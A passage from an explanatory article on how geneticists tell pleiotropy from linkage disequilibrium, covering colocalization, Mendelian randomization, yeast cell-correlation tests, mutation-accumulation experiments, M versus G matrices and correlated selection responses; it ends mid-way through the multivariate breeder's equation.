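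Their second method gains power by estimating how common each combination of effects is across the genome, then calculating the probability that a variant affects too few traits to count as pleiotropic. This can give wrong results when the method estimates that one combination is far more common than the others. A variant near *PIK3CD* had a P value of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ for amyloid and 0.15 for tau, which is no evidence of an effect on tau. The method still classified it as pleiotropic, because it had estimated that variants affecting both markers were about 90 times as common as variants affecting only amyloid. A likely reason is the *APOE* region on chromosome 19, which has a very strong effect on both markers. The method evaluates SNPs one at a time, so the many correlated SNPs around *APOE* can make this combination look common.

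LD also affects the results within that region. Both new methods associated the variant rs429358 with at least four of the five markers and rs7412 with at least three. Both variants have well-known links to Alzheimer's disease. The second method also associated at least four markers with rs2972558, which is near another gene but in LD with rs7412. Biswas and colleagues handle LD only by clumping, which keeps the most significant variant from each correlated group. In the example with A and B, the smaller z-score of each variant is 9.5, so whichever one clumping keeps will pass the minimum rule with a P value of about 2 × 10⁻²¹. The rule controls false associations very well, but it doesn't exclude A or B because both really are associated with both traits.

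### From association to cause

A variant can be associated with several traits, even at very small P values, without affecting any of them. Colocalization provides better evidence that the traits share a causal variant, but it adds up the support over all variants in the region, so it can support a shared variant without identifying it. The causal variant may also be missing from the data. When Giambartolomei and colleagues removed a shared causal variant from simulated data, the posterior probability of a shared variant (H4) usually fell but that of separate variants stayed low, so the omission mainly reduced power.

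Giambartolomei and colleagues warn that a high posterior for H4 "is a measure of correlation, not causality". Near the gene *SORT1*, for example, a single variant appears to change the activity of several genes, which all colocalize with cholesterol even though probably only one of them influences it. The variant would be pleiotropic, but a drug aimed at the wrong gene would not lower cholesterol. Colocalization also cannot show whether a variant affects two traits separately or affects one through the other, so researchers often combine it with Mendelian randomization.

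As in experimental crosses, the most direct evidence for pleiotropy comes from changing one DNA letter in otherwise identical genomes. Geneticists can do this in human liver cells and measure the activity of nearby genes. But they cannot measure traits like body mass index or years of schooling in cells, so the evidence for those traits has to come from statistics, animal experiments and what biologists know about the genes.

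## When one trait causes the other

Some variants in the gene for apolipoprotein B raise both LDL cholesterol and the risk of heart disease. Suppose researchers have ruled out linkage disequilibrium, so that a single DNA change is responsible for both associations. That change could raise LDL, which then damages the arteries, or it could affect the heart by a route that does not involve LDL. Lowering LDL should help to prevent heart disease in the first case, but might do nothing in the second.

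Geneticists call pleiotropy vertical when one trait causes the other, and horizontal when the gene affects each trait separately. Zhang (2023), in *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy*, gives an example of each. The sickle-cell mutation makes haemoglobin clump together when it gives up oxygen. The clumps deform red blood cells, which then block small blood vessels and starve tissues of blood. Each effect causes the next, so this pleiotropy is vertical. Mutations that shorten the protein αB-crystallin are associated with both cataracts and heart-muscle disease. The protein does apparently unrelated jobs in the eye and the heart, so this pleiotropy is horizontal.

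Biologists may reclassify a case of pleiotropy from horizontal to vertical as they learn more. Kerry Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues give an example in *Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping* (2020). One tomato mutation makes the fruit ripen evenly but taste worse. These seemed to be separate effects until biologists learned that the mutation weakens a protein that promotes chloroplast development, and chloroplasts affect both colour and sugar content.

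Some researchers also count pleiotropy as vertical if both traits depend on a common factor, even if neither trait influences the other. Under this definition phenylketonuria is vertical, because its effects on skin and brain both come from a failure to convert one amino acid into another. But darkening the skin would not protect the brain, so researchers who want to know whether one trait causes the other treat such cases as horizontal.

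### Mediation analysis

Mediation analysis compares people with the same level of the first trait. Zhang uses the example of a mutation that raises blood pressure and shortens life. If carriers and non-carriers with similar blood pressure live equally long, the mutation shortens life through its effect on blood pressure. If the gap in life span is as large as it was before matching for blood pressure, the two effects are separate. A smaller gap suggests that the mutation shortens life both through blood pressure and separately from it. Researchers can run the test in both directions, as *A first genetic portrait of synaptonemal complex variation* does for QTL associated with both the number of crossovers and the length of the protein structure that joins paired chromosomes.

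The method assumes that researchers have measured the first trait accurately. Hemani, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Orienting the causal relationship between imprecisely measured traits using GWAS summary data*, worked out the effect of measurement error. Let R be the share of the variance in measured LDL that reflects real differences. Even if a variant affects an outcome only through LDL, adjusting for measured LDL leaves a fraction 1 − R of the association. If R is 0.8, a fifth remains and looks like horizontal pleiotropy. A larger sample only makes this remainder more statistically significant.

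Mediation analysis also assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both traits. People who carry an LDL-raising allele but have average LDL probably have something else that lowers it, such as a good diet. If that diet also protects the heart in other ways, the allele will seem to protect the heart among people with the same LDL.

### Mendelian randomization

Mendelian randomization does not adjust for LDL. It treats the variant as a natural experiment, because which of a parent's two alleles a child inherits is random, much like assignment to a group in a clinical trial. Dividing the variant's effect on heart disease by its effect on LDL gives an estimate of how much one unit of LDL changes the risk. Larsson, Butterworth and Burgess (2023), in *Mendelian randomization for cardiovascular diseases*, list three assumptions:

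- The variant is reliably associated with LDL.
- It is not associated with anything that confounds the relationship between LDL and heart disease.
- It affects heart disease only through LDL.

The third assumption rules out horizontal pleiotropy, so we cannot tell from a single variant whether its pleiotropy is vertical. Hemani, Bowden and Davey Smith (2018), in *Evaluating the potential role of pleiotropy in Mendelian randomization studies*, say that vertical pleiotropy at a single variant is impossible to prove from summary data on two traits alone. They recommend colocalization as a first step, because if a locus affects one trait through the other, the two traits must share a causal variant there. This step mattered in a case Larsson and colleagues mention, where variants near *GIPR*, the gene for a hormone receptor, seemed to show that the hormone affects coronary artery disease, but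 the association came from LD with a variant in a neighbouring gene.

Several variants in different genes provide much better evidence. If LDL causes heart disease, a variant that raises LDL twice as much as another should also raise the risk twice as much, on a logarithmic scale. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes from Genome-Wide Association Study* (Burgess, Foley and Zuber, 2018) shows that eight variants fit this pattern closely, although each affects LDL through a different mechanism. Horizontal pleiotropy could explain the pattern only if all eight genes happened to have separate effects on heart disease in proportion to their effects on LDL.

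The variants could still act through a third trait correlated with LDL cholesterol. Apolipoprotein B, a protein in LDL particles, is a good candidate. Larsson and colleagues report that LDL cholesterol, apolipoprotein B and triglycerides were each associated with coronary artery disease in separate analyses, but only apolipoprotein B remained robustly associated in a joint analysis. The number of particles may therefore matter more than the amount of cholesterol in them.

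C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, gives a very different result. People with more of it have more heart disease. But Burgess and colleagues point to a variant in the protein's own gene that lowers its level by 0.17 standard deviations per copy and has an odds ratio for heart disease of 0.999 (95% interval 0.980 to 1.019). Elsewhere in the genome, some alleles that raise the protein's level are associated with a higher risk of heart disease and others with a lower risk. The protein can't be both harmful and protective, so at least some of these alleles must affect the heart in another way.

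### Correlations among identical cells

Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues wanted a test that depends less on prior judgements about which traits are connected. If one trait influences another, or both depend on a common factor, anything that changes the first trait or the common factor should tend to change the second trait too. This includes random differences between cells, so traits connected by vertical pleiotropy should correlate even among genetically identical cells. If the pleiotropy is horizontal, the traits should correlate only among cells that differ genetically.

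They tested this on budding yeast, which reproduces by growing a bud that becomes a new cell. They used 374 strains from a cross between a yeast from soil near an oak tree and one from a wine barrel. The cells within each strain are clones, and they photographed about 800 per strain. Software measured 167 features, such as cell size, bud angle and the position of the nucleus. Some features exist only at certain stages of budding, which left 5,645 pairs of features that could be measured in the same cell.

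For each pair, the researchers calculated two correlations. The within-strain correlation, r_W, uses each cell's deviation from the average of its own strain, pooled over all strains:

r_W = Σ(x − x̄ₛ)(y − ȳₛ) / √[Σ(x − x̄ₛ)² Σ(y − ȳₛ)²]

Here x and y are a cell's values for the two features, and x̄ₛ and ȳₛ are the averages for its strain. The between-strain correlation, r_B, is the correlation between the strain averages. In this experiment, r_W corresponds to the environmental correlation of quantitative genetics and r_B to the genetic correlation, although r_B also includes non-additive genetic effects. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues compare the sizes of the two correlations. If r_B is about as large as r_W, vertical pleiotropy can explain the between-strain correlation. If r_B is larger, they suspect horizontal pleiotropy.

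They first mapped 41 QTL, of which 36 affected more than one feature. The median QTL affected five features, and one affected 73.

Most pairs of features were nearly uncorrelated among genetically identical cells. The median r_W was below 0.1, and 74% of pairs had an r_W below 0.2. But features that were more correlated were also more likely to share a QTL, as vertical pleiotropy predicts. At least one QTL affected both features in 75% of the pairs with an r_W above 0.2, compared with 36% of the other pairs.

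Many pairs also showed apparent horizontal pleiotropy. The between-strain correlation was significantly larger than the within-strain one in about a quarter of all pairs (1,389 of 5,645), and in 43% of the pairs that shared a QTL. The threshold was strict, so the test would have missed many smaller differences. With 374 strains, a pair with no within-strain correlation would have needed a between-strain correlation of roughly 0.24 to pass. However, many of the features are related to one another, so the pairs are not independent and these percentages do not measure how common horizontal pleiotropy is.

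### Can the within-strain correlation mislead?

Two traits can be connected even when their within-strain correlation is weak. The neck between a cell and its bud cannot be wider than the cell, so the two widths ought to be related. Yet in cells with small buds, neck width and cell size had an r_W of only 0.15, compared with an r_B of 0.40. r_W was low because the neck starts out narrow even in large cells. When the researchers compared only cells at similar points in the division cycle, r_W rose toward r_B.

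They therefore sorted all the cells into 48 stages of division and recalculated the correlations within each stage. For 689 of the 1,389 pairs, this did not narrow the gap between r_W and r_B in any stage, and for another 193 it narrowed the gap by at most 5%. The division cycle explains some of the apparent horizontal pleiotropy, but not most of it. Measurement noise does not seem to explain it, because the two correlations never differed significantly when the researchers assigned cells to made-up strains at random.

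Zhang has a more basic objection. Whether pleiotropy is vertical depends on how a mutation's effects are related, and this can differ from how the traits are related. For example, two features may correlate among identical cells because both change as the cell grows, even though a particular mutation affects each separately. The test would then misclassify horizontal pleiotropy as vertical.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose two features depend on the same protein, but cells of the same strain all contain nearly the same amount of it. The features will not correlate within a strain, because their common cause hardly varies. A mutation that halves the amount of protein will change both features, and the test will count this as horizontal pleiotropy. A gap between r_B and r_W is therefore good evidence that genetic differences connect the features in a way that ordinary variation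 between cells does not, but it doesn't prove that the features have no common cause.

### One gene or several neighbours

Many of the 41 QTL contain several genes. The researchers generally counted QTL as separate only if they were more than 5 cM apart, a distance that covers about eight yeast genes on average. The widest QTL spanned 17 cM. To find out whether single genes were responsible, the researchers swapped individual genes, with a little DNA on either side, between the two parent strains.

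The clearest result came from *HOF1*, a gene involved in cell growth and division that lies in the QTL affecting 73 features. Giving either the wine or the oak strain the other's version reproduced much of the difference between the parents across many features. For *PXL1*, in a QTL affecting 30 features, only the oak version had a strong effect. Swapping a third gene, *RAS1*, had no significant effect on most features, so it is probably not the main cause of the QTL it lies in. The swaps show that *HOF1* and *PXL1* are pleiotropic, but not that any single DNA change in them is.

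The researchers also ran a statistical test on the 27 QTL that affected at least one pair of features with a significantly larger r_B, including the QTL that contain *HOF1* and *PXL1*. For each QTL, they divided the strains by which parent's allele they carried at the marker nearest the QTL, then recalculated r_B in each group. The expected result depends on how the QTL produces the correlation:

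| Cause of the correlation | Strains with one allele | Strains with the other allele |
|---|---|---|
| One variant affects both features | Weaker | Weaker |
| Neighbouring variants affect one feature each | Weaker | Weaker |
| One allele strengthens the connection between the features | Still strong | Weaker |

The first two rows are the same, and Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues acknowledge that nearby variants could look like this kind of horizontal pleiotropy. Suppose a single variant accounts for 20% of the variance between strains in each of two otherwise uncorrelated features. It produces an r_B of 0.20, which falls to zero among strains with the same allele. Two variants with a recombination fraction of 0.05, each affecting a different feature, would produce an r_B of 0.18, which would also fall almost to zero.

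In the third row, the correlation remains strong among strains that all carry the same allele at the QTL. Neighbouring variants at the QTL cannot cause this correlation by being inherited together, because they hardly vary among those strains. At a QTL on chromosome 8, for example, bud shape and the position of the nucleus were correlated among strains with the oak allele but only weakly among those with the wine allele. Several neighbouring variants might still be responsible for this difference between the alleles, but they would be changing how strongly the traits are correlated. This argument applies only to LD at that QTL, because the strains still differ elsewhere in the genome. Linked variants in another region could produce the correlation if their effects depended on the oak allele.

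All 1,108 pairs of features that shared a QTL and had a significantly larger r_B had a lower correlation in at least one group for at least one QTL. About 60% of these drops occurred in both groups and 40% in only one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because chance alone will often lower a correlation in one of two groups. If the alleles divide the strains evenly, chance typically shifts a weak correlation in either group by about 0.05 from its value in the full set, and the largest average drop for any QTL was only 0.07. However, there was no similar drop for pairs of features that the QTL did not affect. The test is therefore fairly convincing about the QTL as a group, but less so about individual pairs of features.

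### Correlations that change

If an allele can strengthen the connection between two features, new mutations should sometimes do so too. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues looked for such mutations in 94 mutation-accumulation lines, which are lineages kept so small that new mutations persist almost regardless of their effect on fitness. Each line carried an average of four single-letter mutations, and the researchers had photographed more than 1,000 cells from every line. Because each line had its own mutations, they calculated the within-strain correlations for each line and looked for outliers.

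Most correlations barely differed between lines, but a few were more than four standard deviations from the average. With 3,731 pairs of features in 94 lines, chance would produce about 20 deviations of that size if the correlations followed a normal distribution. The lines that had unusual correlations for many pairs of features are better evidence of a real effect. Their mutations probably changed how the features depend on each other, although the experiment did not identify which mutation was responsible in any line.

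The drug geldanamycin, which blocks Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold, had a similar effect. When the researchers grew 78 of the 374 strains in three concentrations of the drug, the within-strain correlations changed, and more so at higher concentrations. Two features can therefore be connected in one environment and nearly independent in another, so the same mutation may seem to act vertically in the first and horizontally in the second.

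This matters for a medical strategy called an evolutionary trap, in which doctors use one drug to push microbes or tumours toward a form of resistance that makes them vulnerable to another. The trap fails if a mutation can break the connection between resistance and vulnerability. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues suggest measuring correlations between traits among genetically identical cells under many conditions, and basing traps on the correlations that change least.

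## New mutations as a test

The tests so far use existing genetic differences, which carry LD left by the population's history. Geneticists can avoid this LD by breeding many separate lines from one inbred or clonal ancestor, so that the lines start with no genetic differences, and waiting for mutations. If two traits then change together across the lines, single mutations probably affect both. The main alternative explanation is that some lines have collected more harmful mutations of every kind than others.

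### How lines accumulate mutations

In a mutation-accumulation experiment, researchers breed each line from as few parents as possible in every generation, such as one self-fertilizing worm or one pair of flies. Whether a new mutation spreads or disappears then depends largely on chance. In a line of single selfing worms, a mutation that lowers fitness by 10% still becomes permanent 47% of the time, compared with 50% for a harmless one. After dozens or hundreds of generations, the researchers measure all the traits in every line under the same conditions.

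The lines cannot inherit any LD from the ancestor because the ancestor has no variable loci. All the mutations within a line stay together, but chance determines which mutations occur in the same line. The correlations this produces shrink toward zero as the number of lines grows, and with 67 lines they are typically about 0.12 in either direction.

Geneticists summarize the results in the M matrix, the table of variances and covariances that new mutations add each generation. To estimate it, they first separate real differences between lines from variation among individuals of the same line. Correlations calculated from raw line averages are generally too close to zero because the averages contain measurement error, as *Bias and Evolution of the Mutationally Accessible Phenotypic Space* points out. Geneticists then divide the variances and covariances between lines by twice the number of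 generations. For example, in *Properties of Spontaneous Mutational Variance and Covariance for Wing Size and Shape*, Houle and Fierst (2012) let flies mutate for 192 generations and divided by 384.

The factor of two makes M comparable with G. If each gamete gains U new mutations per generation on average, and one copy of a mutation has effect a, then after t generations an inbred line has accumulated an average of Ut mutations. Each is present in two copies with a total effect of 2a, so the variance between lines is 4Ut·E[a²], where E is the average over mutations. In an outbred population, each individual receives an average of 2U new mutations in single copies, which adds 2U·E[a²] to the variance per generation. Dividing the variance between inbred lines by 2t gives this same quantity. The calculation assumes that two copies have twice the effect of one, which is often not true.

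### What a covariance between lines means

From here on, let a₁ and a₂ be the effects of one mutation, in two copies, on the averages of a line for traits 1 and 2. A line with N mutations changes by the sum of N such effects. Across lines, the covariance of the two sums is:

Cov = E[N]·Cov(a₁, a₂) + Var(N)·E[a₁]·E[a₂]

If mutations arise independently and at the same rate in every line, N follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, λ. Since Cov(a₁, a₂) is E[a₁a₂] − E[a₁]E[a₂], two terms cancel and leave:

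Cov = λ·E[a₁a₂]

If no mutation affects both traits, either a₁ or a₂ is zero for every mutation, and so is the covariance. A covariance other than zero therefore implies pleiotropy, as long as λ is the same in all lines. If λ varies, the formula becomes:

Cov = E[λ]·E[a₁a₂] + Var(λ)·E[a₁]·E[a₂]

The second term does not require pleiotropy. If a mutation damages DNA repair in a few lines, those lines will collect more mutations that lower trait 1 and more that lower trait 2, so they will do badly on both.

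The table gives some examples with an average of six mutations per line and effects of one unit.

| Effects of the mutations | Expected mutations per line (λ) | Covariance | Variance of each trait | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each lowers one trait | 6 in all lines | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Each lowers one trait | 4 in half the lines, 8 in the rest | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Each lowers one trait | 2 in half the lines, 10 in the rest | 4 | 7 | 0.57 |
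| Each raises or lowers one trait, equally often | 2 in half the lines, 10 in the rest | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A fifth lower both traits, the rest lower one | 6 in all lines | 1.2 | 3.6 | 0.33 |
| All affect both, half in the same direction and half in opposite directions | 6 in all lines | 0 | 6 | 0 |

In the last row, pleiotropic effects cancel out, as they can in a genetic correlation. In the fourth row, differences in λ produce a false correlation only if mutations tend to push the traits in a particular direction, as they often do for traits related to fitness and size. *Why are we all not ten feet tall (or point masses)?*, a commentary from November 2026, describes an experiment by King and McGuigan in which three of four fly strains showed a mutational bias towards smaller wings. Houle and Fierst found no consistent bias in wing form in their flies, so differences in λ are less of a worry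 there.

A longer experiment can make this problem worse. If λ has a standard deviation of 20% of its mean and each mutation lowers one trait, the false correlation is 0.11 with six mutations per line but 0.67 with a hundred.

### Flies, worms and amoebae

In *The Effects of Spontaneous Mutation on Quantitative Traits*, Houle, Hughes and colleagues (1994) founded 200 lines of fruit flies from a single copy of the second chromosome, which holds about 40% of the genome. Each generation, they mated one male carrying the chromosome to females with a balancer, a rearranged chromosome that prevents recombination. The flies never had two copies of the mutating chromosome, so recessive harmful mutations could build up without selection removing them. After 33 and 44 generations, they bred flies with two copies of it and tested just over 40 lines each time.

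The mutational correlations between fitness, early and late egg-laying, male and female life span, and productivity ranged from 0.41 to 0.93. Removing a few lines with severe mutations lowered the average only from 0.68 to 0.62, so those lines were not responsible for the high correlations. None of the correlations differed significantly from 1, and Houle and colleagues suggest that most new mutations affect all these traits in similar ways. But the estimates were so imprecise, with some confidence intervals extending above 2, that the experiment could hardly have ruled out a correlation of 1. Some of the traits also overlap by definition. For example, productivity is a measure of egg-laying multiplied by survival, and fitness depends on both.

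The correlation of about 0.6 between early and late egg-laying is more informative, since the researchers measured these in different females. Whether differences in λ could explain it depends on the number of mutations. Earlier experiments gave minimum estimates of 0.07 to 0.15 harmful mutations per second chromosome per generation, or about three to seven after 44 generations. With so few mutations, some lines would have to mutate about five times as fast as others, as in the third row of the table, which seems unlikely for lines with the same ancestor in the same laboratory. (If the true number of mutations was much higher, smaller differences would be enough.) Contamination with a foreign chromosome could also create a correlation, by bringing in many differences at once. The control population was contaminated, but checks on 12 of the mutating lines found no sign of contamination.

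This correlation matters for the theory that animals age because selection is weak against mutations that do harm only late in life, so these mutations accumulate. For that to be the whole explanation, mutations would need largely separate effects on early and late performance. Houle and colleagues conclude that the theory does not fully explain ageing in fruit flies, though mutations that do harm only late in life may still contribute.

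Another fly experiment found much weaker correlations. *Spontaneous Mutational Variances and Covariances for Fitness-Related Traits in Drosophila melanogaster* reports on 176 lines kept by brother-sister mating for 104 to 106 generations. The correlations between egg-laying and survival at two stages of development ranged from −0.11 to 0.25. The two experiments differed in both the traits measured and the exposure to selection. Brother-sister mating soon produces flies with two copies of a new mutation, so selection can remove the most harmful recessive ones. If those mutations also tend to damage several traits at once, their loss would weaken the correlations. The researchers think their values are probably underestimates for this reason.

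*Spontaneous mutational correlations for life-history, morphological and behavioral characters in Caenorhabditis elegans* (2005) examined 67 selfing worm lines after an average of 370 generations. The correlations between traits were higher than chance accumulation of non-pleiotropic mutations would produce in the same lines, which is evidence of extensive pleiotropy. Mutations seemed to affect groups of functionally related traits together, but the groups were not completely separate. For most pairs of traits, the environmental correlation had the same sign as the mutational one but was smaller. By the reasoning of the yeast study in the previous section, this means that ordinary variation among genetically identical worms does not fully account for the connection between the traits.

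Pleiotropy was much harder to find in a social amoeba. *The Rate and Effects of Spontaneous Mutation on Fitness Traits* found few significant correlations between components of fitness. The number of lines that differed from the ancestor in several components was about what one would expect if separate mutations had caused the changes. The researchers conclude that the mutations had little pleiotropy. However, unlike in fine mapping, a lack of data favours this conclusion, because weak effects on a second trait go undetected.

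### Sequenced lines and known mutations

Researchers can now count the mutations in each line by sequencing its DNA. In *Fitness change in relation to mutation number in spontaneous mutation accumulation lines*, Kraemer, Böndel and colleagues (2017) counted them in green algae from five genetic backgrounds and found that lines with more mutations had lost more fitness. This pattern would appear even if every line had the same λ, because some lines get more mutations than others by chance. A better way to check for differences in λ is to test whether the number of mutations varies more between lines than a Poisson distribution predicts.

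Comparing only lines with the same number of mutations can create a false negative correlation. In the first row of the table, among lines with exactly six mutations, each additional mutation for trait 1 means one fewer for trait 2, so the correlation is −1. The distortion is small if most mutations affect neither trait.

The number of changes can be evidence of pleiotropy. *The Effects of De Novo Mutation on Gene Expression* (2024) examined 28 lines of the same alga with more than 2,600 mutations in total, or about 93 per line. An average of 1,407 genes per line had changed activity, about 15 per mutation. Unless most of these changes are spurious, many mutations must have affected the activity of more than one gene. Much of this pleiotropy could be vertical, because a change in one gene's activity can alter the activity of many others.

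All the mutations in a line occur together, so even a full list of them does not show which one affects a trait. Crossing the line back to its ancestor breaks up this association. In *Inferring the distribution of fitness effects of spontaneous mutations in Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, researchers crossed six algal lines with a compatible ancestor and obtained 1,526 recombinant lines, each with about half of the mutations in its mutated parent. There were nearly 400 mutations, too many to estimate each effect reliably, so they estimated the distribution of effects. Most effects were small and a few were large. The researchers measured only growth rate, but measuring a second trait in the same cross could test for pleiotropy.

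When each line carries one known mutation, researchers can compare each mutant with the unmutated control instead of estimating a covariance. *Quantitative and Molecular Genetic Analyses of Mutations Increasing Drosophila Life Span* tested 50 fly lines with mutations that lengthen life and found that 44 also differed from the control in resistance to starvation at one week of age, with higher resistance in 16 lines and lower resistance in 28. Although 88% of the mutations affected both traits, the mutational correlation between life span and resistance would be only −0.26 if all the effects were the same size. These mutations are not a random sample, because the researchers chose them for their effect on life span. Such data are also used in the dispute over how many traits a typical mutation affects.

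A single mutation can affect two traits through two different genes, for example by deleting a stretch of DNA that contains both genes. In the experiment, this would correctly count as pleiotropy of the mutation, even if neither gene is pleiotropic.

### Comparing M with G

Mutation-accumulation experiments show whether new mutations affect both traits, but not why the traits are correlated in a natural population or a herd. To find that out, geneticists compare M with G.

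If selection did not act on the mutations, M and G would have the same correlations. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* gives the additive variance at equilibrium as V_A = 2N_e·V_m, where N_e is the effective population size and V_m is the variance that mutation adds per generation. The same formula applies to covariances, so 2N_e cancels out of the correlation. V_m is typically about 0.1% of the environmental variance, so with an effective size of 250, the additive variance would be half the environmental variance.

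In practice, the two correlations often differ. Houle and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.6 between early and late egg-laying among new mutations, but the genetic correlation was slightly negative in the fly population that had supplied the chromosome. For survival and speed of development, earlier experiments had found a correlation of about 0.9 among new mutations but only about 0.25 in a natural population.

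LD could produce such a difference, because G has an LD part and M does not, but selection can also produce one without any LD. Suppose every new mutation changes each trait by one unit, with 80% lowering both traits and 20% raising one and lowering the other. The mutational correlation is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Selection quickly removes the alleles that lower both traits, say after 40 generations on average, while those with opposite effects last 200 generations. Their contributions to G are proportional to 0.8 × 40 = 32 and 0.2 × 200 = 40, so the genetic correlation is (32 − 40)/72, or −0.11. These persistence times are realistic, since their average across new mutations, 72 generations, falls within the range of 33 to 167 that Houle and colleagues calculated from the ratio of additive to mutational variance.

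Inbreeding provides some evidence for this explanation. Recessive harmful alleles can persist in an outbred population because most carriers have only one copy. Inbreeding flies from such populations produces offspring with two copies, and Houle and colleagues note that the traits then show strong positive correlations. LD alone would not predict this pattern. The outbred population thus still contains many alleles that harm several traits, but their effects are mostly hidden.

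The opposite disagreement, a strong correlation in G and none in M, suggests LD but does not prove it either. Chebib and Guillaume's simulations showed that selection can produce a strong genetic correlation from pleiotropic mutations whose effects on the two traits are uncorrelated, by keeping the mutations whose effects match.

Agreement between M and G means that pleiotropy could explain the genetic correlation without LD. The case is stronger if species also differ in the same pattern. Jiang and Zhang (2023), in *Detecting natural selection in trait-trait coevolution*, explain that recombination should confine correlations caused by LD to close relatives, whereas pleiotropic mutations can make traits evolve together over much longer periods. *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings* (July 2026) reports that in fly wings, the pattern of mutational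 and standing variation within a species matches the rates at which wing shape has evolved among species.

Wings have nevertheless evolved far more slowly than their genetic variation would allow, so some form of selection must be limiting their evolution. The 2026 study measured fitness and wing shape in a laboratory population, using 2,110 parents and 91,632 offspring. It attributes this selection to pleiotropic side effects, meaning that alleles that alter the wing disappear mainly because they do harm elsewhere in the body.

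### Do surviving alleles resemble new mutations?

If pleiotropic mutations are more harmful, selection should remove them faster, and the alleles that survive in a population should be less pleiotropic than new ones. *Pleiotropic Mutations Are Subject to Strong Stabilizing Selection* tested whether selection removes pleiotropic mutations faster in males of another fly, *Drosophila serrata*, using the activity of 855 genes as traits. At equilibrium, selection removes as much variance per generation as mutation adds, so the strength of selection, s, is the mutational variance divided by the standing genetic variance. The researchers estimated the mutational variance from mutation-accumulation lines and the standing variance from inbred lines derived from an outbred population.

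For single traits, s was above 0.02 in 17% of cases. Above that value, mutation could replace all the standing variance in fewer than 50 generations. The researchers then divided the traits at random into sets of five and looked for combinations that shared pleiotropic mutations. For these combinations, the median s was three times as large, and s was above 0.02 in 46% of them.

The true difference is probably smaller, because the method was best at finding combinations to which mutation had added a lot of variance, and this variance is the numerator of s. The researchers acknowledge that their results are biased towards large effects and probably overestimate the average strength of selection. *Maintenance of Complex Trait Variation*, a 2021 review, describes the result as "some evidence" that selection is stronger on pleiotropic mutations.

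Mutations with large effects account for most of M in most experiments. Variance depends on the square of the effect, so one mutation with an effect of ten units contributes as much as a hundred with an effect of one unit. Estes, Phillips and colleagues (2004) kept worm lines at a range of population sizes and found that highly harmful mutations accounted for most of the mutational variance. DNA sequencing suggested that many other mutations had no measurable effect on fitness in the laboratory. In sequenced fly lines, *Spontaneous mutations and the origin and maintenance of quantitative genetic variation* (2016) found that new mutations had much larger effects than the variants already present in a natural population. M may therefore be a poor guide to the many small effects that make up most of G. Repeating the experiment can also give a different M, especially when each line has only a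 few mutations, as in the yeast lines of the previous section.

Houle and Fierst founded 75 lines from each of two inbred ancestors and measured the positions of 12 vein intersections on the wings of about 12,000 flies. Mutation had produced variation in at least 19 of 21 possible dimensions of wing size and shape, but the two ancestors gave quite different M matrices. They used each matrix to predict how wing shape would respond to selection in 10,000 random directions. The two predictions typically differed by 49°, compared with 82° for pairs of random directions. In one direction, the lines from one ancestor had 108 times as much mutational variance as the lines from the other.

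Chance sampling of large mutations could explain some of this, but probably not all. The ancestor with the smaller M had at least twice the other's DNA mutation rate, so its mutations must have had smaller effects on the wing or hit relevant genes less often. Engineered mutations also show that the starting genotype matters. *Rapid evolutionary change in trait correlations of single proteins* (2024) took 21 versions of a yellow fluorescent protein, each with a different single mutation, and added an average of 0.84 amino-acid changes per molecule. The correlations between the protein's traits differed significantly among the 21 versions. An M matrix from one inbred strain may therefore be a poor guide to mutations in a genetically varied population.

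Dominance also complicates the comparison of M with G. In Houle and Fierst's flies, one copy of a mutation had about a quarter of the effect of two. The M estimated from flies with single copies was little more than a third as large as the M estimated from fully inbred lines. Harmful alleles in an outbred population are mostly present in single copies, so the smaller M is the better comparison with G for them. The larger M is better for harmless alleles, which can become common. Houle and Fierst expect the relevant M for wings to lie between the two.

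## Artificial selection against a correlation

Selecting on one trait usually changes others. Van Etten (2025), in *Artificial selection for flower size in Brassica rapa reveals moderate heritability*, bred lines of field mustard for large or small flowers. After four generations, flower diameter differed by 90% between the lines, and flowering time, seed set and biomass had also changed.

Geneticists can also select against a correlation, for example by breeding from plants with unusually long filaments and short corolla tubes. Selection can separate two traits even when they share most of their genes, sometimes within ten generations, so separating them doesn't show that LD had linked them and recombination broke the link. To learn about the cause, researchers have to look at how the correlation itself changes, how replicate lines differ, and what happens after selection stops.

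### Predicting the response

Suppose a breeder selects on trait X alone and wants to know how much trait Y will change in the next generation. The correlated response is:

CR(Y) = i · h(X) · h(Y) · r(A) · σ(PY)

Here i is the selection intensity, how far the chosen parents' average for X exceeds the population average, in phenotypic standard deviations. A trait's heritability, h², is the share of its phenotypic variance that is additive genetic, and h is the square root of h². The genetic correlation is r(A), and the phenotypic standard deviation of Y is σ(PY).

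In the formula, i·h(X) is the number of genetic standard deviations by which the chosen parents exceed the average additive value for X. Multiplying by r(A) gives their expected advantage for Y in genetic standard deviations, and multiplying by h(Y)·σ(PY), the size of one such standard deviation, converts that advantage to Y's units. For example, a breeder might keep the best fifth of the animals (i = 1.4) when the heritabilities of X and Y are 0.36 and 0.49 (so h(X) = 0.6 and h(Y) = 0.7), r(A) is 0.5 and σ(PY) is 10 units. Y then changes by 1.4 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 10, or about 2.9 units. Pleiotropy and LD both contribute to r(A), so the response in the first generation is the same whichever of them causes the correlation.

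Researchers can also work backward from the responses to a realized genetic correlation. They select some lines on X and others on Y, and measure the direct response R and the correlated response CR in each. The intensities and heritabilities then cancel out:

r(A)² = [CR(Y)/R(X)] × [CR(X)/R(Y)]

If selection on X raises X by 4 units and Y by 3, while selection on Y raises Y by 5 units and X by 2.4, then r(A)² is 0.75 × 0.48 = 0.36 and the realized correlation is 0.6.

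Realized correlations don't always match those in the original population. *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection* describes a good match for wing and thorax length in fruit flies. But in another experiment, selecting for more bristles of one kind changed a second trait, while selecting for fewer did not. The equation predicts equal responses in both directions, and such asymmetries seem too common for chance sampling of alleles alone to explain.

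For selection on several traits at once, geneticists use the multivariate form:

Δz = Gβ

Δz lists the changes in the trait means, and G is the G matrix. The selection gradient, β, lists how strongly relative fitness depends on each trait when the others stay the same. For two traits, this gives:

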